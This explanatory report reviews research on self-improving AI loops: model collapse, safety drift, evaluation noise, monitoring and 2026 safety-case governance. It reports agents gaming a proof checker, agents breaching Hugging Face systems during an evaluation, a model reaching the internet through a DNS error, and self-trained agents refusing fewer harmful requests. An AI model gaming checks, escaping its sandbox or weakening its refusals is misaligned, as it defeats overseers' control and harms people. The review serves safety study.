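It is unclear how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, the kind at which the agents failed, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress where results are easy to verify, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but don't think this would lead to an explosion. They may be wrong about the explosion, because many advances in AI have come from scaling up and tuning known methods, and agents are already good at tuning.

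Researchers would have to follow several development cycles to measure the feedback, estimating how much each new model adds to research and how much harder the next improvement has become. The ignition test was an attempt at the first estimate for harnesses, where a trial takes comparatively few resources, but even there the results were too noisy to settle the question.

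## Would collapse make the loop safer or more dangerous?

Collapse could make a self-improving loop safer by ruining the systems inside it before any becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. This argument is partly right, but it assumes that a collapsing system loses its dangerous abilities along with its useful ones, and that developers then stop.

### Collapse as a brake

An agent that trains on its own mistakes becomes a worse researcher and contributes less to the next agent. Developers notice that the new version is no better, discard it and use their computing power for something else, so the intelligence explosion Good described never starts.

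Suppose each round of research would make the agent 10 per cent more productive, but the errors it picks up in training reduce its productivity by 12 per cent. It ends each round at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its earlier productivity, and after ten rounds it is at 72 per cent of where it started. The loop would break even if the errors reduced productivity by about 9 per cent per round.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more careful version of the argument in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses how AI might go from human level to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. They think self-improvement could stall fairly quickly because developers can't expand feedback and evaluation fast enough at the required quality. Strong optimisation soon exhausts a fixed benchmark, after which the score either stops rising or rises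 because the system is fitting the benchmark's bugs. Above human level, there are no human solutions to compare with. Open-ended goals such as scientific progress don't run out, but they give feedback so rarely that progress becomes slow and noisy.

A loop that can't distinguish good changes from bad ones will stop improving, even if all its models remain sound.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, connect the argument to John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that below some critical level of complexity, each machine would build a simpler one, while above it the process could become explosive. Zhang et al. suspect that a similar threshold applies to self-improving AI and that current models are below it. They point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on outside benchmarks. But nobody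 has a measure of complexity for language models, so the threshold remains a hypothesis. Even if it exists, it could not be relied on for safety, because a small advance could push a loop past it.

### What happens to a failed run

Developers who have kept the old weights and data lose only one run when a model collapses. If one run in five avoids collapse and brings a gain of 10 per cent, progress continues but takes five times as many runs as it would without collapse.

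Discarding failed models can also raise the proportion of remaining models with hidden damage. Suppose that out of 100 new models, 60 can no longer code, 20 code well but have become unsafe or overconfident, and 20 are sound. A coding test removes the first 60, which were too incompetent to do much harm. Half of the remaining 40 are unsafe or overconfident, compared with a fifth of the original 100.

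The brake argument therefore depends on abilities decaying together, and there are reasons to expect they won't. A model that learns from finite samples loses rare knowledge first, while its typical performance holds up. Self-graded training can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, which damages its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

Safety training is also vulnerable because a reward for correct code doesn't measure whether the model would refuse a harmful request. An update that improves coding and weakens refusals gets the same reward as one that only improves coding, so nothing in the reward corrects the weakening.

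### Better reasoning, fewer refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several self-improving systems for this kind of drift by comparing models before and after self-training. Some of the models were trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play system that checks its answers by running code. Every model's safety scores fell after self-training, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, the decline was gradual. An outside check that keeps answers correct therefore does not protect behaviour that it doesn't test.

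Additional safety training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training.

In a later experiment, Liu, Fu and Ho (*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, 2026) trained three small models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with another self-training method, EVOL-RL. The models' reasoning improved, but they refused fewer of 520 harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rates for EVOL-RL.

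| Model | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B) | 99.04% | 69.85% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 98.65% | 75.38% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 96.22% | 72.13% |

Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss. They identified the internal features that contributed most to refusals, less than 2 per cent of all features, and added a training penalty for changes in how active these features were. Refusal rates stayed above 95 per cent, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as it did without the penalty.

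So the loss does not seem inevitable, at least in small models. However, the paper gives two values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8. In a separate test on the Llama model, a strength of 0.5 kept the refusal rate at only about 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.1. A strength of 0.8 also made the model refuse some harmless requests, though fewer than 18 per cent of them. The method also protects only behaviour that someone has identified in advance as needing protection.

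These models had become more willing to help people pursue harmful goals, though they had not started to pursue such goals themselves. If we count refusing as an ability, this is a partial self-training collapse alongside a bootstrap gain in reasoning. The reasoning scores alone would have made the training look successful.

### Losing safety without any training

Changes to the harness can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues ran a coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and had it write down strategies for later use. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and carried out 20.6 per cent, up from 0.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

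They also used a program called AFlow to optimise the sequence of steps a model follows to answer coding questions. After 20 rounds, the model refused 5.6 per cent of harmful requests, down from 36.3 per cent. The new sequence looked harmless. The model made three independent attempts and then combined them into one answer. But the combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request could do more harm.

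*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the longer prompts, rather than the content of the notes, could be to blame. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks. For comparison, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how often web agents carried out harmful requests.

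| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had little effect. The notes described how to get things done but not when to stop, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. Notes about past refusals reduced the harm, but then the agents also refused harmless tasks.

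Part of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. In a second set of tests, on household tasks, the researchers examined cases in which the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Depending on the model, they attributed 18 to 39 per cent of these cases mainly to better formatting, which let the agent complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. One assistant built a tool that hid private details only when asked to. The assistants that rewrote themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, while unchanged copies completed 35.7 per cent. But the self-rewriting assistants also failed the safety test in 316 of 720 cases, and the unchanged copies never failed it.

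That contrast is misleading, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the modified assistant failed and the unchanged one did not. Across all 3,435 attempts at the candidate tasks, the modified assistants failed 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24 per cent). The difference is still clear, but the candidate tasks also came from a search for failures, so neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often such assistants would fail in ordinary use.

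Deleting the notes or restoring the old harness should undo this kind of damage. Self-modification also doesn't always make an agent behave worse. In AIDE², the rate of apparent reward hacking fell as the harness improved.

### Could a flawed agent damage its successor?

A bad habit in a research agent could do more harm than one in a personal assistant, because it could affect every system the agent helps to build. An agent that kept its coding skill but became overconfident might accept wrong labels in the training data, loosen a test that seems too strict, or conclude from a weak experiment that a safety method works. If it also wrote the tests for its successor, good scores on them would provide little reassurance.

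In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues worry that someone who compromised a research agent inside an AI company could subtly influence future systems, because these agents have access to sensitive code, data and models. An accidental flaw in an agent could have the same effect. However, Sarma and colleagues note that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

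There is some evidence that agents carry flaws from one task to another. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents save procedures from past tasks, then erased everything else and gave them new, harmless tasks. In 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, a saved procedure led to harm during the new tasks. The researchers had deliberately included malicious tasks among the earlier ones, so this does not show how often agents would pick up unsafe procedures in normal work. For one agent, checking procedures both when it saved them and when it reused them cut the rate of harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

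It is a long way from there to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step on such a path needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not automatically support the rest. Applied to a flawed research agent, this gives:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent becomes less safe while its task skills hold up or improve | Demonstrated in small self-trained models and in larger models with changed harnesses |
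| It carries an unsafe procedure into later tasks | Demonstrated after deliberately malicious tasks |
| Its flaws damage the data, tests or safety research for its successor | Plausible, but none of these experiments tested it |
| The successor becomes more capable and keeps the flaw, and nobody notices | Conjecture |
| The successor causes a catastrophe that people can't stop | Conjecture |

The fourth step is particularly demanding because the flaw has to be serious enough to matter later but mild enough not to spoil the research in the meantime. Overconfidence may not qualify, since an agent that trusts bad experiments will probably build a weak successor. Weaker refusals fit better, because an agent doesn't need strong refusals to do excellent research.

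### Danger without collapse

Others worry more about a loop that works. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Nobody can measure both on a common scale, so the gap is only a way of framing the question. A growing gap may be harmless if the safeguards started with plenty of margin, and a gap may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

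The argument about speed is that a loop could produce models faster than a company can evaluate them. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three months and the loop produces a new model every month. When the first evaluation ends, the company has three newer models. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them.

Capable agents are also harder to evaluate safely. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents caused harm by using abilities that worked well, not because they had collapsed.

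Genewein and colleagues expect more incidents in which groups of agents find ways around their evaluators. Developers design an automated evaluator for the behaviour they anticipate, so agents that search hard enough may find behaviour it can't judge. In one study they describe, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. The checker failed even though proof checkers are about as good an outside check as anyone has. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

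Successful improvement could also strengthen oversight, as Anthropic's agents' results on weak-to-strong supervision suggest. But those agents had a score to guide them, which most safety research lacks. If agents speed up research mainly where a program can grade the results, they may improve capabilities faster than the means of controlling them.

### Better checks remove the brake

Whoever fixes collapse also removes a limit on growth. In the example of the agent whose research would make it 10 per cent more productive each round, suppose developers introduce better automated checks, which reduce the loss from errors and change nothing else:

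| Productivity lost to errors per round | Net change per round | Productivity after ten rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −3.2% | 0.72 |
| 6% | +3.4% | 1.40 |
| 1% | +8.9% | 2.35 |

Halving the errors turns a decaying loop into a growing one. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues list AI-generated evaluations as a way past the bottleneck that might otherwise stall progress. Protecting safe behaviour can also help keep the loop going. If Liu and colleagues' method works at scale, developers would keep both the refusals and the full gain in reasoning, and would have one less reason to stop.

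Existing safeguards protect the loop but also slow it. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on self-evolving agents cut the rate of harmful changes adopted from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5 per cent. This trade-off comes from errors in the safeguards' checks, so more accurate checks would reduce it and speed up the loop.

Leaving the checks poor would probably not make the loop safer, because developers will improve some of them anyway. Tests of coding and mathematics cost little to run, and those skills are worth money. The tests most likely to stay poor are those of calibration, safety and research judgement. The loop could then keep improving in the abilities its developers measure while the others decay, which is the uneven degradation that makes a flawed agent dangerous.

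Developers who want a slower loop can limit its computing power, its access or the number of rounds, or pause training, and still keep good tests. Unlike collapse, which slows every developer who has not solved it, these limits slow only the developers who accept them. Genewein and colleagues expect that competition between companies and countries may override such limits.

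## Would developers notice a failing loop in time?

Developers can pause a loop or go back to an earlier version only if they notice something is wrong. The score they see most often is the one the loop optimizes, and it can keep rising while the system gets worse.

Majority-vote training is the clearest case of a failure developers could miss. In the experiments of He and colleagues, a developer who watched only the reward would have mistaken the collapse for steady progress. A score from an outside check is harder to inflate, but a loop that keeps the highest-scoring results also keeps results that scored well by chance.

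### Improvement by luck

Suppose a loop tests 99 rewrites of an agent, all exactly as good as the original. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation s. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest measured score will on average be about 2.5s above the true score. With s = 0.03, the loop would show a gain of about 0.075 although nothing had improved.

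The gain would even seem to arrive in steps. The first rewrite has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original's score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and the last has a 1 in 100 chance of beating all the others. The chances for all the rewrites add up to about 4.2, so a loop that accepts every new best score would accept about four useless rewrites.

The 0.03 error is only an illustration, but AIDE²'s main run also had 99 rewrites and gained 0.075. If its error were that size, its selection scores would be much weaker evidence of progress than its results on outside benchmarks.

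Real errors are partly shared across rewrites, which makes the effect smaller. An unusually easy set of test questions raises every rewrite's score, so it doesn't help one beat another. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that only about half of the error variance was specific to each rewrite in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. If the same were true in the example, the apparent gain would fall from 0.075 to about 0.053.

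In each round of these loops, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When the loop used 16 questions for selection, the final score on them was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

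Hu and Tang also tried stricter acceptance rules, including one that required the winner to win again on a second half of the questions. None of the rules led to better results over a whole run than keeping the best-scoring instructions. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions did remove the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so such a test could expose a false gain of 20 points but not one of 3.

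Luck matters much less in some settings. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated searches for conventional machine-learning models on 58 datasets. Picking the best of 80 candidates by test score made accuracy look only 0.27 points higher than picking by validation score. One reason is that the candidates were scored on the same test examples, which cancelled many of the errors. Because the effect varies by setting, developers have to measure the error in their own loop to tell how much of a gain to believe.

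Developers also have to keep the test results away from the agents. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems tended to report the candidate with the best test result, even when another had better training and validation results.

### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, gave their research agents no control over scoring. The agents entered 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The researchers split the labelled data before the search began and kept that split throughout. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers used 10 per cent to score candidates during the search and the remaining 10 per cent to choose the final submission.

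The agents never saw the answers in the two smaller parts. A separate program ran each candidate and returned only that candidate's search score to the agents. Neither the search nor the final choice used the competition's own test set.

For comparison, the researchers let agents make their own splits and report their own scores, as earlier systems had done. The table shows the average percentile rank on the competition leaderboards, where 100 is best.

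| Search time | Hidden, consistent evaluation | Self-reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The benefit is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 according to these figures, but 13.0 and 18.4 according to the paper's text. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the benefit is clear either way. The agents that scored themselves did no better after 72 hours than after 24.

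Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of stagnation on overfitting, where agents tune their solutions too closely to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise is the better explanation. When each candidate has its own data split, a poor candidate can win because its split was easy. In one case, a bug gave a perfect score on any data, and no later candidate could beat that score.

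Their results support this view, because once the evaluation was consistent, choosing the final submission by search score worked almost as well as choosing it by score on the unused 10 per cent. The agents had therefore not overfitted the search data much. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also starts from the observation that research agents could badly overfit a validation set they reuse, but usually overfit it only slightly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that overfitting may get worse as agents get more computing power.

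The comparison changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether the hidden answers or the fixed split mattered more. Hiding the evaluation makes a score more trustworthy, but the score still measures the same things, so a loop that lost its safety training would pass.

### Tests of rare cases

A held-out test can miss a serious loss because its score is an average. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions includes ten about rare cases, and the model goes from answering all ten correctly to answering none correctly. Its accuracy falls by one point, which is less than the test's random error of about 1.5 points. If the model also improves by two points on common questions, its total score goes up.

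*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "inversion" for cases where the overall score favours a candidate that earned it by damaging an important part of the problem. It adds that once an agent has a strong baseline, the remaining differences in overall score are often within the noise, and separate scores for each part are then the only useful guide.

A separate test with 300 rare cases would immediately reveal the loss in the example. But someone has to think of those cases first, and people are likely to leave out the kind of knowledge that model collapse removes earliest.

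### Diversity of outputs

Developers can measure how varied a model's answers are without an answer key, for example by counting different answers or tracking the entropy of the model's word predictions. A sharp fall is a reason to look closer, but training with true answers also lowers entropy, because a model becomes less uncertain as it learns.

A high starting entropy doesn't mean that a model is safe either. The base models that He and colleagues trained on majority votes started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but failed sooner. Entropy can also recover after a collapse, as it did in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) for agents given an extra reward for accurate predictions. An alarm for low entropy might have switched off after those agents had collapsed.

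Developers could also screen text before training a model on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of text by its range of vocabulary, its share of rare phrases, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. The score ranked collections by how much machine-written text they contained, even when that text came from a model family not used in the setup. A simple alarm threshold gave four times as many false alarms as intended, but a better statistical method largely corrected this.

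In a self-improving loop, developers already know that the model wrote the text and want to know whether it is getting worse. Myakala and colleagues did not test text from repeated rounds of training. In their small follow-up experiment, the machine-written text also caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so it is unclear what harm the alarm would have prevented.

### Confidence

A model can become more certain of its mistakes while its accuracy stays the same. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own unchecked answers. The researchers gave the original model and the version from each round the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

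The original model was already far too confident, averaging 96.3 per cent confidence while answering 57.3 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers therefore rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same correction to the later models. Any difference between a later model's average confidence and its accuracy shows how far training has moved it from the calibrated start.

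| Training data in each round | Accuracy after five rounds | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of the model's answers | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| A random half of them | 56.4% | −0.3 points |
| The half it was most confident in (one seed) | 56.2% | +4.6 points |
| Half its own answers, half reference answers | 56.9% | −19.0 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in any version, so an accuracy test would have missed all of these shifts. With standard self-training, the model became overconfident, and accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. That is a difference of about eight questions, but a broader measure of the same effect got worse in all three runs. For a research agent, this could be the most harmful kind of error, since people are least likely to check its most confident conclusions.

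The usual measure of calibration error would not have shown most of the change. It rose by only 0.015, because a model with an average confidence of 96.3 per cent has little room to become more confident.

Mixing in reference answers, a standard defence against model collapse, made the model much too cautious. Another rescaling removed most of the error, so this problem is easier to fix than a loss of knowledge. The researchers could find the right scale without an answer key by matching the new model's average uncertainty to that of the calibrated original.

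Training the model on a random half of its answers left it well calibrated, but training it on the more confident half made it almost as overconfident as training it on the full set. One would expect this if each round trains the model on its own most certain answers. But Sumit and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed and one selection rule, and they describe it as a warning rather than a result.

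They traced most of the overconfidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling method that drops unlikely words. When they removed both causes, again with one seed, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat throughout, so a monitor of output diversity would have shown nothing wrong, but the model still became underconfident by 7.3 points.

If calibration always failed before accuracy, developers could use calibration failures as an early warning. The study tested this idea and found support in only one of three runs. The other two were inconclusive, and accuracy never fell in any run, so there was no later failure to predict. The experiment also measured a small model's confidence in multiple-choice answers, which is much simpler than an agent's confidence in a research conclusion.

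### Predicting a collapse

The most direct sign of failure in self-graded training is a growing gap between the reward the model gives itself and the reward it would get if its answers were checked against correct ones. Developers need some correct answers to measure this gap, so it is hardest to measure on tasks where those are scarce, which is also where developers are most tempted to use self-grading.

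He and colleagues used the gap to compare seven models. They trained each on majority votes and recorded the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of its rewards were accurate. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, which used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define the collapse step by comparison with the true reward. The test requires letting a model collapse, so developers can use it to help choose a model but not to get warning of trouble in a run that matters.

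Ding tried to predict collapse in a small transformer from measurements taken before training. The predictions ranked runs well by risk. When one run collapsed and another stayed stable, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87 per cent of the time. But the yes-or-no forecasts were correct only 71 per cent of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Nearly all the errors were missed collapses, partly because the links between problems changed during training.

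Signals from the run itself have done better. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested an alarm that went off when entropy had fallen, the agent's predictions were nearly perfect, and its episodes were almost at the maximum length. The researchers set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then tested them on other runs. The alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before the three new collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is promising, but three collapses is a small sample. An alarm that catches only 40 per cent of collapses would still catch all three about 6 per cent of the time.

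*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar signal. An agent's reward collapsed about fifteen steps after a jump in the number of turns it took per task. The guide suggests acting when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its normal level, but calls this a rule of thumb.

An alarm can detect nearly all failures and still come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied single responses in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself. On a Mistral model, alarms based on the model's internal activity caught 99 per cent of the failures, but usually only after the repetition had begun. On two other models, the alarms came before most of the failures.

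### The price of noticing late

Fifteen training steps are enough time to catch a failing loop if a program is monitoring it and a recent copy of the model exists. Without a copy, the damage may be permanent. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, nothing the researchers tried revived a collapsed agent, including 120 more training steps and gradually removing the reward that had caused the problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* found that a bonus for varied answers could be strong enough to protect a healthy model but too weak to rescue one that had already collapsed.

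Slow damage over many rounds is harder to catch, especially if it follows an early improvement, as in Guo and colleagues' unfiltered chain of texts. Even a steady loss can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose accuracy falls by half a point each round, and developers compare each new model with the original on 600 held-out questions. The random error of this comparison is about 2 points. If they act only when the loss reaches twice that error, they will wait about eight rounds. To detect the loss after one round, they would need 64 times as many questions, or 38,400.

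More questions don't remove the variation between training runs. If runs of the same recipe typically score about a point above or below the recipe's average, developers would need about 32 runs of each of two recipes to detect a half-point difference with the same certainty. That many runs is practical for a very small model but not for a large one. Even for changes to a harness, Srikanth and colleagues did not have the budget for enough runs to settle their ignition test.

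After eight rounds, the fault may also have spread beyond the latest model, because the loop has produced training data, notes and perhaps tests in every round. Going back to an older model removes the fault only if the developers can work out when the fault started and discard everything the loop has produced since.

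## What evidence should be required before such a loop is run?

A failing loop can look healthy for many rounds, so developers need evidence before they start one as well as alarms while it runs. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a *safety case* for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, an agent's high grade is not evidence that the agent can't alter its grade.

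### What developers and outside bodies ask for

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

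*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists technical advice for developers. They should clean their training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is in a test. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because grading it could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments where agents run) with copies of the model they are training, and store agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them.

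These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a loop like AIDE², which rewrites a harness around a frozen model. OpenAI has since closed part of this gap. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

Several senior people, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also says that the leaders in charge of the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

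Everyone on that list belongs to the organisation that wants the run to go ahead. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess several claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the scheme but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

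Other rules set thresholds for capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made self-improvement one of three tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In that version, a model was High in self-improvement if it helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It was Critical if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would infer this from either a superhuman research agent or several months in which new model generations took a fifth of the time they took in 2024.

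The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework had one threshold for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and another for a system that could replace any Google team working on AI at a similar cost. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess automated research against an early warning threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison of three developers, found that all three had set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were insufficient.

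In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four minimum safeguards for automated AI research. Staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how their company trains and tests its models. The company should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, tell its government quickly about any catastrophic risk, and protect its critical software from theft.

Groups outside the AI companies mostly ask for information. Sarma and colleagues at RAND found no systematic reporting on how much of companies' research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that recent transparency laws do not focus on such indicators. The think tank IFP wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines on rapid capability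 gains, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. OpenAI also says that it and its competitors should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

| Document or proposal | Growth in capability | Degradation | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Indirectly, through a review before each run continues | Cheating and unsafe behaviour, but not lost knowledge | No, company guidelines |
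| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's capability levels | Yes | No | No, company policies |
| Clymer and colleagues' safeguards | Yes | Only if staff understand training well enough to spot it | No, a proposal |
| Reporting on research automation | Yes | No | No, a proposal |
| California and EU law | Through severe risks, not measures of automation | Only if it creates a severe risk | Yes |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the legal requirements. Its processes for severe risks cover released models, but they cover internal models only in some cases where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A research loop could run inside a company for months before it contributed to a released model.

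The gap for degradation matters because a model in the loop can lose rare knowledge or calibration without crossing any capability threshold. The model might even stay below a threshold for longer, because damage can lower its scores.

### How OpenAI decided to stop in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026 but never cited a gradual loss of ability as a reason. In the smallest case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

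The larger pauses followed security incidents. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

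On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited access to the internet. A second model that monitors the one in training detected the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

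InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

Developers will find it easier to stop a loop for a break-in than for slow decay, because a break-in has a date, a cause and usually a repair. A half-point drop in a model's rare knowledge triggers no alert, so a developer who wants to stop because of decay has to choose the limit in advance.

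The pauses also show that stopping one model may do little to slow a company down. After new restrictions on Astra took effect on 7 August, computing power allocated to models of its class fell by a further 59.2 per cent within a week. But OpenAI found that the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total computing power fell by only about 2 per cent. If a research loop involves several models, pausing only the most capable one could leave most of the loop running.

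OpenAI has made stopping a research job much faster. Its Control Room system gives each job an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks before producing output. Raj reports that output ends within 35 seconds after a person or a monitoring model orders a job to stop. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused until it works again.

Deciding whether to pause an agent takes longer. Under the rules Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that a likely security violation was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the activity, so an agent could keep working for an hour before the 35 seconds began. The monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

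### A staged case

The following case combines these guidelines with the experiments on collapse and self-improvement. No company or regulator has adopted it. It lists the claims in the order a developer would need them. The first two need evidence before the loop starts, the next two need evidence from short and then longer runs, and the last needs evidence before an improved agent takes over the work of making improvements.

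| Claim | Test | Supporting result | Result that stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator is independent and resists gaming | Other agents try to raise the grade dishonestly, and people submit work with planted faults | Nobody alters the grading, and the evaluator rejects all the faulty work | An agent reads hidden answers, changes the grading or gets faulty work accepted |
| People can halt the loop and roll it back | Developers plant a harmless, marked fault, let it spread, then stop the loop without warning | All jobs stop in time, and staff find everything the fault reached | A job keeps running, or staff miss something the fault reached |
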